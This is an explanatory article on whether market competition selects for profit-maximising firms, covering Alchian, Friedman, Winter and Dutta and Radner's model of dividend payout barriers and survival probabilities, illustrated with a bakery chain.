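# Survival and profit as objectives: how competition shapes firms and automated organisations over the long run

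## What it means for a firm to survive

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Few believe that every manager tries to, or could, so they usually defend the assumption by appealing to competition. On this view, known as the market selection argument, a firm run any other way will eventually lose its money or its financing and close, so the firms still trading will be those that behave as profit-maximisers would, whatever their managers intend. The argument dates from the middle of the twentieth century and is most closely linked with Milton Friedman and, more sceptically, Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Whether it holds depends on what "survive" and "profit" mean, and economists have used each word in several senses.

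Firms often fail, but theorists long paid little attention to failure. Roy Radner's lecture *Economic Survival* (1995) reports that in American manufacturing between 1967 and 1982, more than 60 per cent of firms left their industry within five years of entering it, and almost 80 per cent within ten. Leaving an industry is not always failure, since an owner may sell a healthy firm or move into another trade, but exit is common enough that a theory of firms should include some account of how they end.

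### A small firm's accounts

Suppose someone opens a bakery with $50,000, which is the bakery's capital. Its earnings each year are its takings minus its costs, and can be negative. Any money the owner takes out, for personal use or to pay investors, is a withdrawal. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) calculate next year's capital as this year's capital, minus the withdrawal, plus the earnings. The owner cannot withdraw more than the bakery's capital and, in their model, cannot add money later.

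In the first year the owner withdraws $10,000 and the bakery earns $20,000, which leaves $60,000. In the second year the owner withdraws $20,000, a supermarket opens nearby, and the bakery loses $15,000, which leaves $25,000. In the third year the owner withdraws another $10,000 and the bakery loses another $15,000. The bakery fails at this point, because its capital is zero and it has to close. Without the withdrawals, the same three years of trading would have left $40,000 in the business. Money kept in the firm insures it against bad years, and every withdrawal reduces that insurance.

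The owner took $10,000 at once, $20,000 a year later and $10,000 a year after that. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now could earn interest in the meantime. At 10 per cent interest, $1.10 a year from now is worth $1 today. Converting later sums to their present value in this way is called discounting. After discounting, the owner's three sums are worth about $36,400 in today's money.

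Profit, as Dutta and Radner define it, is the same sum worked out on opening day, when nobody yet knows how things will go, and averaged over everything that might happen. If the owner had thought this bad run and a long prosperous one worth $90,000 equally likely, the bakery's profit would have been about $63,200. That is more than the $50,000 it took to open, so opening was a reasonable decision even though the bakery failed. Dutta and Radner let time run continuously and write profit as

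$$E\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dW(t),$$

where $W(t)$ is the total withdrawn up to time $t$, $r$ is the rate of interest, $T$ is the moment of failure (infinite if the firm never fails) and $E$ stands for the average over possible futures. From here on "profit" has this meaning, except with authors who use it for earnings.

Dutta and Radner object to calling a firm's total earnings "profit", though the usage is common, including in everyday speech. In their model, withdrawals do nothing to raise earnings and bring failure closer, after which the firm earns nothing. An owner who wanted to maximise total earnings would therefore never withdraw any money, and the investors would never see a return. Nobody would knowingly invest in such a firm, which is a good reason not to call what it maximises profit.

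It is a simplification to assume that a firm fails as soon as its cash reaches zero, since a real baker with an empty account might find a new backer. Dutta and Radner reply that raising new money is costly, and that if the cost rises after each crisis, the owner will eventually prefer to sell the ovens.

### Four senses of survival

In the strictest sense, a firm survives if its capital never falls to zero. No one can observe this, since every company's record is finite, and models express it as a probability. Breaking even on average is not enough. In *Capitalism's Growth Imperative*, Gordon and Rosenthal consider a firm that pays out just enough to keep its capital constant if returns match expectations. They find that it is practically certain to go bankrupt in the long run. If a firm's capital never grows, a run of losses will eventually exceed it.

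Survival can also mean outlasting particular rivals, in which case their fate matters as much as the firm's own. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power, meaning it can affect its competitors, may give up some profit and reduce its own chances of survival, yet still be more likely to survive than its profit-maximising competitors because it has hurt them more.

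Research on investors mostly measures survival by wealth. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, survey models in which traders bet or invest against one another, and a trader vanishes when their share of total wealth tends to zero. A trader can vanish in this sense without ever going bankrupt.

Biologists, for their part, count descendants. A bakery has none in the literal sense, but chains open branches, former employees set up on their own with the same recipes and routines, and competitors imitate what seems to work. An organisation together with all its copies is a lineage, and the lineage continues for as long as any member of it is still trading. (How close a copy has to be before it counts is a question about inheritance, and for firms it is a hard one.)

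A firm can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, whichever two one picks:

| Succeeds in | Fails in | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Outlasting rivals | Never failing | The bakery's only competitor closes in March and the bakery itself in June. |
| Never failing | Keeping a share of wealth | A shop adds $1,000 to its capital every year without fail, while total wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. |
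| Continuing through copies | Never failing | The bakery closes, but two former apprentices run lasting shops on its recipes and methods. |
| Outlasting rivals | Keeping a share of wealth | The last typewriter maker has seen off all the others, and its share of the country's wealth still shrinks towards zero. |
| Continuing through copies | Outlasting rivals | A café closes a year before the one across the road, but its three branches trade on. |
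| Continuing through copies | Keeping a share of wealth | Vendors go on copying one design of street stall, so the number of stalls holds steady, each on the same small capital, while the rest of the economy grows. |

The cases are invented, but a similar split appears in formal work. *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001) models two groups of agents who meet at random, with stakes that can bankrupt them. Agents in one group maximise their expected gain from each encounter, while those in the other maximise their chance of avoiding bankruptcy in it. In equilibrium, the cautious group always makes up more than half of the population and can come close to being all of it. Yet the agents who maximise gain always hold at least half of the wealth, and their share can approach the whole over time.

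### Survival as an aim and as a filter

A person's objective may be to survive. In *Survival under Production Uncertainty*, Majumdar and Radner (1992) remark that economists stress "achieving the best" over "averting failure". They suggest that some people, such as a small farmer or the manager of a firm, may be better described as trying to stay above a minimum, which for the farmer might be enough to eat.

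Survival can also act as a filter that selects people and firms by what they do, even if they have other aims. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago by car, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them shrewd, though they chose it by chance and need not have cared how far they got. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes too, although no driver has changed course.

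Aiming at survival changes how a firm behaves. Radner's *Linear Models Of Economic Survival Under Production Uncertainty* compares a passive agent, which simply lasts or does not, with an active one, which picks investments to maximise its chance of lasting. In some cases the active agent does best to seek out risk whenever its funds fall below a critical level. For example, a bakery with $5,000 in the bank and $15,000 of rent due cannot cover the rent through ordinary trading, but a large, risky wedding order might cover it. An agent that cares only about survival can therefore look reckless for a while, and an observer who expects every such agent to be cautious will misread its behaviour.

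Needing to survive in order to pursue a goal is easily confused with having survival as the goal. In an essay on goals in nature, Jamie Freestone observes that things better at perpetuating themselves tend to persist, and concedes that this is tautological. Freestone then calls self-perpetuation the "final goal" of living things, on the grounds that nothing can pursue any other goal without first continuing to exist. That makes survival a precondition for other goals, but it doesn't make survival a goal itself. The lucky drivers needed petrol to keep going, but it does not follow that they were driving in order to find it.

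A firm's long life is also not good evidence of any aim, or even of skill. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Someone who saw only those pairs might well look for a special reason they had lasted, even though it was chance. Alchian advises inferring nothing from a firm's having lasted a century until one knows how many firms started alongside it and how large and frequent their risks were.

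### Whether "what persists is what we see" says anything

In its simplest form, the filter is the claim that what persists is what we see. This is close to true by definition, and critics of Darwin have long made the same complaint about biology. If "the fittest" means those that survive and breed, no observation could count against the claim that the fittest survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry notes that biologists have often invited this objection by defining fitness as the rate of reproduction. The claim that successful firms survive has the same problem when success is measured by survival.

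In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective and should not be the sole objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) identify the problem. One can describe any course of events as maximising some function, such as one that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Nobody could use such a function to choose or predict, because nobody knows its values until afterwards.

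The most popular reply among philosophers of biology treats fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and an organism can have a strong tendency to leave offspring but, through bad luck, leave none. Saying that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring then links a tendency to a result that may not follow. It is hard, however, to specify the tendency exactly. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, one organism leaves two offspring every year while another alternates between one and three. Both average two a year, but if parents die after breeding, the first has 1,024 living descendants after ten years and the second has 243. Average offspring is therefore the wrong measure, and the list of corrections it needs (for variation, for lopsided distributions, for circumstances in which more variation helps) may be endless. *The structure of evolution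 by natural selection* presents the whole debate as one that philosophers dropped without settling, and rejects six reasons for thinking otherwise, including the dispositional account.

A particular claim about selection can have content even if the general slogan has none, so economists need not wait for philosophers to settle the question. Such a claim needs a trait that can be measured before anyone knows which firms will last, a description of the environment, and a prediction about how common the trait will become. Alchian gives an example in which the trait is the amount of labour a firm uses relative to its machinery, and the environment is a rise in real wages. Firms that rely heavily on labour now have higher costs than the rest, so more of them should close. The average ratio of labour to capital among the remaining firms should therefore fall, even if every businessman truthfully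 tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce.

That prediction could be wrong, perhaps because labour-heavy firms give better service and keep their customers. The average could also shift as predicted without any firm closing, if firms respond to the higher wages by buying machines. A researcher therefore has to separate firms that changed from firms that closed.

The claim about profit can take the same form. The trait is the owner's rule for how much money to withdraw from the firm. In the environment, earnings depend partly on luck, a firm closes when its capital reaches zero, and new firms have to find investors. The prediction is about the proportion of profit-maximisers among firms still operating after a long time, which should be high according to the market selection argument. In Dutta and Radner's model, it falls towards zero because owners who maximise profit withdraw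 money the firm would need to survive a long run of losses.

Does competition leave firms that behave as if they maximised profit, or firms of some other kind? A firm run by habit counts as a profit-maximiser here if its habits are the ones a profit-maximiser would choose. Blume and Easley split the question into whether the market selects for profit-maximisers and whether the economy ends up behaving as though no other firms existed. The first would not guarantee the second, because what each firm earns depends on prices, and prices depend on which other firms have capital.

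## The argument that competition leaves only profit-maximisers

In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of the product. Textbooks instead describe a firm that expands its output until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Roy Harrod, whose paper accompanied theirs, thought the textbook prediction might still hold. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Harrod suggested that a sort of natural selection would favour the decisions with the best results, so that entrepreneurs would "grope" towards maximum profit even if they never quite reached it.

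The quarrel resumed in 1946, when Richard Lester argued that businessmen do not think in textbook terms and Fritz Machlup replied that they do. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces Alchian's 1950 paper to a class in which Alchian was going through their articles. Alchian thought both men had missed the point, because how an owner thinks does not determine whether the business lasts. A colleague, Stephen Enke, urged him to write the idea up, though Alchian considered it too obvious to publish. All these writers used "profit" to mean earnings, and in what follows a maximiser is a firm that achieves the highest earnings available to it.

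### Alchian's weaker claim

A baker might choose between opening a second shop, which is equally likely to earn $60,000 or lose $20,000, and staying put, which would earn between $10,000 and $20,000. The second shop has the higher average and the wider spread. Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, calls it nonsense to ask which choice maximises profit, since each has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. It may be clear after the year ends which choice would have earned more, but beforehand the baker can only ask which range is preferable, and that depends on how much the baker minds a loss. Choosing by the average ignores the spread.

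Even if no firm can work out the best action, economists can still look at results. Alchian argues that the economy "adopts" firms whose actions happen to suit the conditions, much as the only drivers who could keep going were those who happened to take the road with petrol. Firms that make a profit continue, while those that make losses disappear.

A firm's survival depends on how it performs relative to its competitors, so it can survive without coming near the best possible performance. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If every bakery in a town wastes at least a fifth of its flour, the one that wastes exactly a fifth may do very well.

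Owners also learn, mostly by copying. They notice what successful firms have in common and adopt it, which is how Alchian explains customary mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets. Some copy badly, and a few of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. Alchian names imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. How common a practice becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely it is to last once tried. He warns that an economist who expects firms to converge on the ideal response to each change may be "pushing his luck too far".

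### From positive profits to "as if" maximising

Enke was less cautious. In a 1951 article quoted by Blume and Easley, he argued that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible position will earn the "normal profits" they need to survive, meaning a return just high enough to make it worth keeping money in the trade. An economist can then make predictions about the industry as if every firm knew how to maximise profit.

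Competition could turn a weak test into a strict one by lowering earnings until only the maximum is enough to survive. Suppose the only bakery in a town could earn $80,000 a year more than its owner needs to stay in business, but the owner is slack and earns only $30,000 more. The bakery is in no danger. Then others open, prices fall, and every bakery's earnings drop by $80,000 a year. A perfectly run bakery now just gets by, while the slack one falls short by $50,000 a year until it closes. Alchian had already considered this argument and rejected it because he thought perfect competition was a very implausible assumption.

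Friedman's version, in a 1953 essay on method, became the famous one. He held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, and Friedman thought firms similarly behave as if they had calculated how to maximise their expected returns. In his account, a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else. If it happens to match what a well-informed maximiser would do, the firm prospers and expands; otherwise the firm tends to lose resources and can continue only with outside money. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, describes this as the extreme form of the selection argument and Alchian's as much milder, because a firm can do better than its rivals without behaving optimally.

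Friedman relied even more on the record of the maximisation hypothesis, which he said had been used repeatedly without being contradicted. Much of that record may not help to choose between theories. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, complains that economists count successful predictions in favour of the standard theory even when rival theories predict the same thing. For example, if wages rise and industries then employ fewer people per machine, that fits Friedman's claim and Alchian's weaker one equally well.

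### Penrose's objection to the biology

In 1952 Edith Penrose, who later became known for a theory of how firms grow, attacked the use of biological analogies in this debate. According to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she distinguished analogies that only brighten the prose from those meant to explain. She argued that an explanatory analogy works only if the two things have enough in common, and that firms and organisms do not. People run firms deliberately, and their search for profit is part of any explanation of what firms do. She also feared that talk of natural selection would make the growth of big business look inevitable and draw attention away from public policy. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to raising a perfect rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

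Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory stood without the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of an earlier draft found it helpful. Levallois largely supports this. The reasoning in the 1950 paper is statistical, and owes as much to the physics of gases, where randomly moving particles produce orderly averages, as to Darwin. Penrose's point about purpose is harder to dismiss. Alchian never denied that owners have aims, but selection explains less of an industry's improvement when owners learn and adjust faster.

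Gojon (2023), a student conference paper, reports another objection from Penrose, that if economists could tell which firms will survive, they would also know how to make a profit. This counts against anyone who claims to pick the winning firm, but less against a forecast that a wage rise will hurt firms with many employees. A baker may know this too and gain nothing from it if every rival also knows it. Penrose softened her position later in life, and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

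### What the stronger argument assumes

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in a Yale dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). Hodgson (1994) notes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique is much less well known than Friedman's essay. Winter built simple models of firms competing in an industry over time to find out when selection would favour maximisers. Winter later recalled that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

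Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. Some firms already behave as maximisers would.
2. Those firms earn more than the others.
3. Firms that earn more grow, and keep behaving in the same way as they do so.
4. Firms that earn less eventually close.
5. Conditions stay the same for long enough for this to happen.

Selection can only favour behaviour that some firm has tried. Alchian thought random variety might supply the right behaviour, just as someone at the racecourse will pick all eight winners if enough people bet at random. But with ten horses in each race, there are 100 million ways to fill in the card. A bakery makes far more than eight decisions, and the right opening hours may depend on the rent, the staff and the recipes. Trial and error may not find the best combination either. Alchian compares a firm using it to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap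 of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again before it can reach the top of the heap.

*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) shows how Friedman's side could reply. In Luo's model, one firm enters the industry each period, whether or not entry is profitable. It produces a randomly chosen amount that never changes, and its costs and the demand for its product are also random. The firm adds its earnings to its wealth and closes if its wealth falls below zero.

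Every new product takes some sales from the others. There is always a small chance that the next firm will have the best technology and the most favourable demand, and will produce close to the most profitable amount given both. As such firms keep arriving, they push down the prices that everyone else can charge. Luo proves that if firms are tiny compared with the market, entry is cheap and enough time passes, it is almost certain that only firms of this kind remain, even though no firm in the model tries to maximise anything. However, the model's firms differ in only a few respects and make only one decision, so random search succeeds much more easily than it would for a real firm.

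The claim that maximisers earn more than other firms is true by definition only when all of them face the same circumstances. A well-run bakery in a back street may earn less than a badly run one beside the station. In Luo's model, a firm that earns as much as its poor technology allows still closes. Schaffer also shows that firms with market power can outlast maximisers by harming them.

Luck can also make results a poor guide to skill. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on both skill and luck. Luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, outstanding results come to reflect luck more than skill, and selection on results can work against the most skilled firms.

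### Growth from reinvested earnings

Friedman allowed that a firm might hit on the right behaviour by "random chance". But growth can make a way of doing business more common only if firms stick to it. Suppose a bakery picks its prices each January by rolling dice, and one year it rolls the best possible prices. It earns well and opens a second shop. The next January it rolls again, and now both shops may have bad prices.

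Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter took up this problem in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In their theory, a firm has capabilities and decision rules at any given time, and it follows those rules instead of calculating the best action afresh. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) credit the book with applying variation, replication and selection to firms, although how faithfully organisations pass on their routines is a separate question.

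One of the book's models comes close to confirming Friedman's claim. As Blume and Easley summarise it, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices never change, and every firm has access to the same technology. The same way of running a firm is therefore always the most profitable. Firms that follow it grow the fastest and come to dominate, so in the long run the industry looks as if every firm maximised profit.

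If a firm earns $\rho$ on each dollar of capital and keeps a fraction $s$ of its earnings, its capital grows at the rate

$$g = s\rho.$$

Imagine an industry in which maximisers start with a tenth of the capital and earn 10 per cent a year on it. The remaining firms are slack and earn 6 per cent. If everyone reinvests everything, the ratio of the maximisers' capital to the slack firms' capital after $n$ years is

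$$\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{1.10}{1.06}\right)^n.$$

The maximisers overtake the slack firms after about 60 years and hold roughly four-fifths of the capital after a century, although no slack firm has closed or made a loss. Market selection can therefore work through growth alone, but the result depends on how much of their earnings firms reinvest. If the maximisers paid half their earnings to their owners, their capital would grow at 5 per cent a year, compared with 6 per cent for the slack firms, and the maximisers' share would shrink.

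The assumption of fixed prices matters too, because a type of firm that spreads can change the conditions that made it successful. Bakeries that employ many skilled bakers might earn the most while bakers' wages are low. As they expand, they bid up wages until bakeries with more machinery do better, and when those expand, wages may fall again. Nelson and Winter recognised that the ranking of decision rules could change with market conditions, but did not analyse the problem across the whole economy. Blume and Easley did so in a 2002 paper and found that if an economy of this kind settles down, only maximisers remain. However, it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way. This result supports the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who argued in 1957 that anyone who relies on selection to justify assuming maximisation should model the selection itself.

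### Exit, and how long it takes

Slackness does not always force a firm to close. The only bakery in town can waste money for decades, as Enke tacitly accepted when he limited his claim to firms in active competition. Large organisations may be safe even when they have rivals. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports work by William Barnett, who assumed that large organisations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure. They can therefore survive without being strong competitors, whereas small organisations that survive without this protection tend to be strong. Barnett predicted that the large survivors would put less competitive pressure on others, and found that they did.

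Friedman's supporters can answer that high earnings attract new firms and that no protection lasts forever. The result in Luo's model depends entirely on new firms, which enter every period at low cost. In a trade that needs a licence or an expensive factory, they may enter too rarely to threaten existing firms. Enke's restriction is therefore sensible, but it leaves economists without a reason to assume that firms maximise profit where competition is weak.

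Competition may also work too slowly to leave only profit-maximisers. The maximisers in the example above needed about 60 years to overtake firms that earned 4 percentage points less, and few trades go that long without a change in technology, tastes or the law. Such changes make it harder to learn from experience. A baker who raises prices in the same year that a nearby factory closes cannot easily tell what effect the new prices had. Alchian writes that in these circumstances trial and error "becomes survival or death".

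Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison modelled competition between organisations, using parameter values that reflected a large body of evidence. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports that industries in their models take a very long time to settle, and that stronger strategies often fail to displace weaker ones that became established early. A defender of the argument can still say that selection pushes firms towards profit maximisation. That may be enough to predict how an industry will respond to a tax, but it does not show that today's firms are close to maximising profit. Winter thinks a good theory of the firm would help economists tell when profit maximisation is a reasonable working assumption.

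### Which profit, and how much risk

Even if all five premises held, it would be unclear what the surviving firms maximise. Alchian's "positive profits" are past earnings, whereas Friedman's "expected returns" are a forecast. In Luo's model, firms keep everything they earn, and the selection Nelson and Winter describe depends on reinvestment. In both cases, the argument does not specify how much an owner can withdraw, or at what risk to the firm.

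Friedman acknowledged in a footnote that people might rank uncertain returns by their average monetary value or by the average satisfaction they bring, but he set the issue aside as not basic to his argument. The choice between these measures can determine which firms survive. Suppose that each of a thousand firms stakes all its capital every year on a venture that has a 60 per cent chance of doubling it and otherwise loses it all. Another thousand earn a safe 10 per cent a year. Every firm starts with $100,000 and pays nothing out.

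The gamblers' expected return is 20 per cent a year, so they are the maximisers if maximising means getting the highest average return. After ten years, about six of them are left, while all thousand cautious firms are still trading. Those six hold around $600 million in total, more than twice the roughly $260 million held by the cautious firms. After another ten years, the gamblers have almost certainly all gone.

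## How a survival-maximising firm differs from a profit-maximising one

The firms in that example paid nothing to their owners, but most people start firms to take money out of them. Dutta and Radner modelled a single firm to work out how withdrawals affect its chances of survival, assuming for now that someone has agreed to fund it.

In the simplest version, the owner decides only when to withdraw money and how much, and cannot change how the firm trades. The firm's yearly earnings follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s$, and each year's earnings are independent of the last. Money flows in and out continuously, so the firm's capital fluctuates throughout the year, and the firm fails the first time its capital reaches zero.

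Suppose the bakery has grown into a chain that earns 1 million dollars a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million, so it makes a loss in about three years out of ten. In millions of dollars, the mean is $m = 1$ and the variance is $s = 4$. Investors discount at 10 per cent, so $r = 0.1$. The chain starts with 5.74 million in capital, the amount a profit-maximiser would choose to hold.

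### The chance of never failing

Suppose the owner withdraws a steady amount $w$ each year, less than the chain earns on average. To lose 2 million of its capital, the chain has to lose 1 million and then another million. The second loss is exactly as likely as the first, because $m$, $s$ and $w$ stay the same however much capital is left. The chance of ever losing 2 million is therefore the square of the chance of ever losing 1 million, and the chance of ever losing 3 million is the cube. It follows that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the starting capital $y$. Dutta and Radner give the probability of never failing as

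$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}.$$

A chain that pays nothing out has about a 94 per cent chance of surviving forever. If the owner takes 0.5 million a year, the chance falls to 76 per cent, and at 0.9 million it falls to 25 per cent. Most of the danger comes early. Once a chain that pays out 0.5 million a year has built up 20 million in capital, its chance of ever failing is less than 1 per cent.

If the owner withdraws everything the chain earns on average, the probability that it survives forever is zero, which agrees with the finding in *Capitalism's Growth Imperative* about firms that do not grow. All such chains would eventually fail, half of them within about 18 years, but a few would last so long that the average life is infinite.

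### What the survival-maximiser chooses

An owner who cares only about survival withdraws nothing, since every withdrawal makes failure more likely. If the owner can also choose between ways of trading, the formula implies choosing the one with the highest ratio of mean to variance, $m/s$.

For example, the chain could concentrate on supplying bread to hospitals, which would earn only 0.6 million a year on average, with a variance of 1.2. The ratio of average earnings to variance is 0.5 for hospitals and 0.25 for shops, so the survival-maximiser chooses hospitals. If the chain starts with the same capital and pays nothing out, its chance of ever failing falls from nearly 6 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

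The survival-maximiser makes this choice at every level of capital. Even an owner with 50 million in reserve chooses hospitals over shops, because extra earnings are useful to such an owner only as protection, and hospitals still offer more of it. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, proved a similar result for an agent who wants to put off failure but discounts the future. This agent also takes the same action at every level of wealth, and that action approaches the one with the highest $m/s$ as the discount rate approaches zero.

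Dutta compared this survival-maximising agent with one who maximises lifetime satisfaction and will accept some danger in return for a better life now. His measure of failure gives less weight to later failures. Both agents become safer by this measure as their starting wealth grows, but the survival-maximiser's measure falls so much faster that its ratio to the other agent's tends to zero.

The rule may also help explain why Majumdar and Radner found that agents become reckless when their funds run low. Suppose the chain's suppliers start to demand cash, and every way it can trade now loses half a million a year on average. If one way has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, their ratios of mean to variance are −0.5 and −0.125, so the riskier one has the higher ratio.

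### Earnings that nobody receives

The example illustrates Dutta and Radner's objection to calling earnings profit. Starting from 5.74 million, the chain that never pays anything out has expected earnings worth about 9.7 million today, compared with about 7.6 million for the profit-maximising chain, which fails sooner. Yet the first chain's investors receive nothing, while the second's receive withdrawals worth 10 million.

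### The payout barrier

The question of how best to take money out of a risky business predates this debate about market selection. Bodnariu, Engler and Rodosthenous (2026), in *Outrunning the Omega Clock*, trace it to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who asked how a company should pay dividends to maximise their expected discounted total before ruin. Dutta and Radner credit Shubik and Thompson (1959), in *Games of economic survival*, with finding the form of the answer in a related discrete-time model.

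A dollar left in the firm may be worth more than a dollar paid to the owner, because it makes the firm less likely to fail, which would end all future withdrawals. In the example, the first dollar of capital adds $4.20 to profit. The next dollar adds $1.32 when the chain holds $3 million, and exactly $1 when it holds $5.74 million. Beyond that point, money is worth more outside the firm than in it. The profit-maximiser therefore withdraws nothing while capital is below $5.74 million, and takes out everything above that level, which is called the payout barrier.

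The barrier can be worked out in a few steps. Let $V(y)$ be the firm's profit when its capital is $y$. Below the barrier, investors receive no money, so their only return is the expected rise in $V$. This has to match the interest on an investment of the same value:

$$\tfrac{s}{2}V'' + mV' = rV.$$

The first term is there because $V$ is curved, which makes losses hurt more than equal gains help. Functions of the form $e^{xy}$ solve the equation when $x$ is a root of

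$$\tfrac{s}{2}x^2 + mx - r = 0.$$

This quadratic has one positive root, $\theta$, and one negative root, $-\lambda$. A firm without capital has failed, so $V(0) = 0$, and the solution must be

$$V(y) = C\left(e^{\theta y} - e^{-\lambda y}\right).$$

At the barrier $b$, any extra dollar goes straight to the owner, so $V'(b) = 1$. This fixes the constant:

$$C = \frac{1}{\theta e^{\theta b} + \lambda e^{-\lambda b}}.$$

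The best barrier makes $C$ as large as possible, and therefore makes the denominator as small as possible. Setting the denominator's derivative to zero gives $\theta^2 e^{\theta b} = \lambda^2 e^{-\lambda b}$, and hence

$$b^* = \frac{2}{\theta + \lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lambda}{\theta}.$$

The firm's current capital does not appear in this formula, so the owner has no reason to move the barrier after a good or bad year. For the bakery chain, the quadratic is $2x^2 + x - 0.1 = 0$, with roots of about 0.0854 and −0.5854. The barrier is therefore $(2/0.6708) \times \ln 6.854$, or about 5.74 million.

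At the barrier, profit is exactly $m/r$, or 10 million, the value of a guaranteed income of 1 million a year. But a chain with guaranteed earnings would not need a reserve, so its owner could take out 5.74 million on the first day and still collect 1 million a year, for a total value of 15.74 million. Risk therefore costs the investors 5.74 million, the whole reserve.

### Why the profit-maximiser is certain to fail

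Under a barrier policy, the owner takes out the surplus from good years but does not make up the losses from bad ones. The chain therefore never holds more than 5.74 million, however long it has prospered. Whenever capital is at the barrier, there is some chance that it will fall to zero before it gets back. That chance may be tiny, but it does not shrink over time, and the chain faces it repeatedly until it eventually fails.

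The steady payer also faces bad runs, but its reserve tends to grow, so each run is less likely to ruin it than the one before. If the risk shrinks fast enough, the firm's total chance of ruin can stay below 100%, however long it operates.

Dutta and Radner also proved that the profit-maximiser's expected life is finite, and derived a formula for it. From the barrier, it is

$$\frac{s}{2m^2}\left(e^{2mb^*/s} - 1\right) - \frac{b^*}{m},$$

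which is about 27.5 years for the bakery chain. Over that time the investors can expect to receive about 33 million in total, made up of the initial capital and 27.5 years of average earnings. Discounting reduces this to 10 million.

The table compares several policies for the same chain, all starting with 5.74 million in capital.

| What the owner withdraws | Profit (millions) | Chance of never failing | Average life |
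|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 94% | infinite |
| 0.5 million a year | 4.4 | 76% | infinite |
| 0.9 million a year | 6.9 | 25% | infinite |
| 1 million a year | 7.2 | 0 | infinite |
| Everything above 10 million | 7.9 | 0 | 274 years |
| Everything above 7 million | 9.7 | 0 | 57 years |
| Everything above 5.74 million | 10 | 0 | 27.5 years |

In the last three rows, raising the barrier above the profit-maximising level lengthens the chain's expected life proportionally far more than it reduces profit. A barrier of 7 million lowers profit by about 3 per cent and doubles expected life, while a barrier of 10 million lowers profit by about a fifth and makes expected life ten times as long. Near the profit-maximising barrier, a small change hardly affects profit, but expected life rises exponentially with the height of the barrier. An owner who is slightly too cautious to maximise profit may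 therefore run a much longer-lived firm. In the laboratory experiment *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, people managing a cash reserve did hoard too much when survival and profit conflicted.

Similar results appear in models with other kinds of earnings. *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (2025) simulates an insurer whose claims cluster because each one temporarily makes others more likely. The insurer tends to be ruined earlier under the policy that is best for shareholders than with no dividends and no new capital. *Stochastic Control of Dividends with a Drawdown Penalty* (2025) notes that dividend-maximising strategies always end in ruin, which could get an insurer into trouble with its regulator, and adds a penalty for time spent far below the firm's previous peak.

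### How appetite for risk rises with capital

If the owner can choose how the firm trades as well as when to withdraw money, the profit-maximiser no longer keeps to one way of trading. Radner and Shepp (1996), in *Risk vs. Profit-Potential*, solved this problem for a firm with a fixed list of options, each with its own mean and variance of earnings. As its reserve grows, the firm moves to options with more variance per dollar of expected earnings. Dutta and Radner extended this to firms whose options change with their size.

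When capital is near zero, the profit-maximiser chooses the same option as the survival-maximiser, the one with the highest $m/s$. At the barrier, it chooses the highest $m$ and ignores the variance. Its choice changes because of the curvature of $V$. Over a short time, an option adds $mV' + \tfrac{s}{2}V''$ to the firm's expected value. Below the barrier $V''$ is negative, so variance reduces expected value, but this effect shrinks as capital grows and disappears at the barrier. There, each dollar of a small gain goes to the owner, and each dollar of a small loss reduces the firm's value by almost exactly one dollar.

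Suppose the bakery chain can again choose between supplying hospitals and running shops. By the same equations, a profit-maximiser would supply hospitals while the chain has less than about 2.13 million in capital and run shops above that, whereas a survival-maximiser would never open the shops. The hospital business makes a low reserve less dangerous, so the profit-maximiser's best barrier falls from 5.74 million to about 5.32 million.

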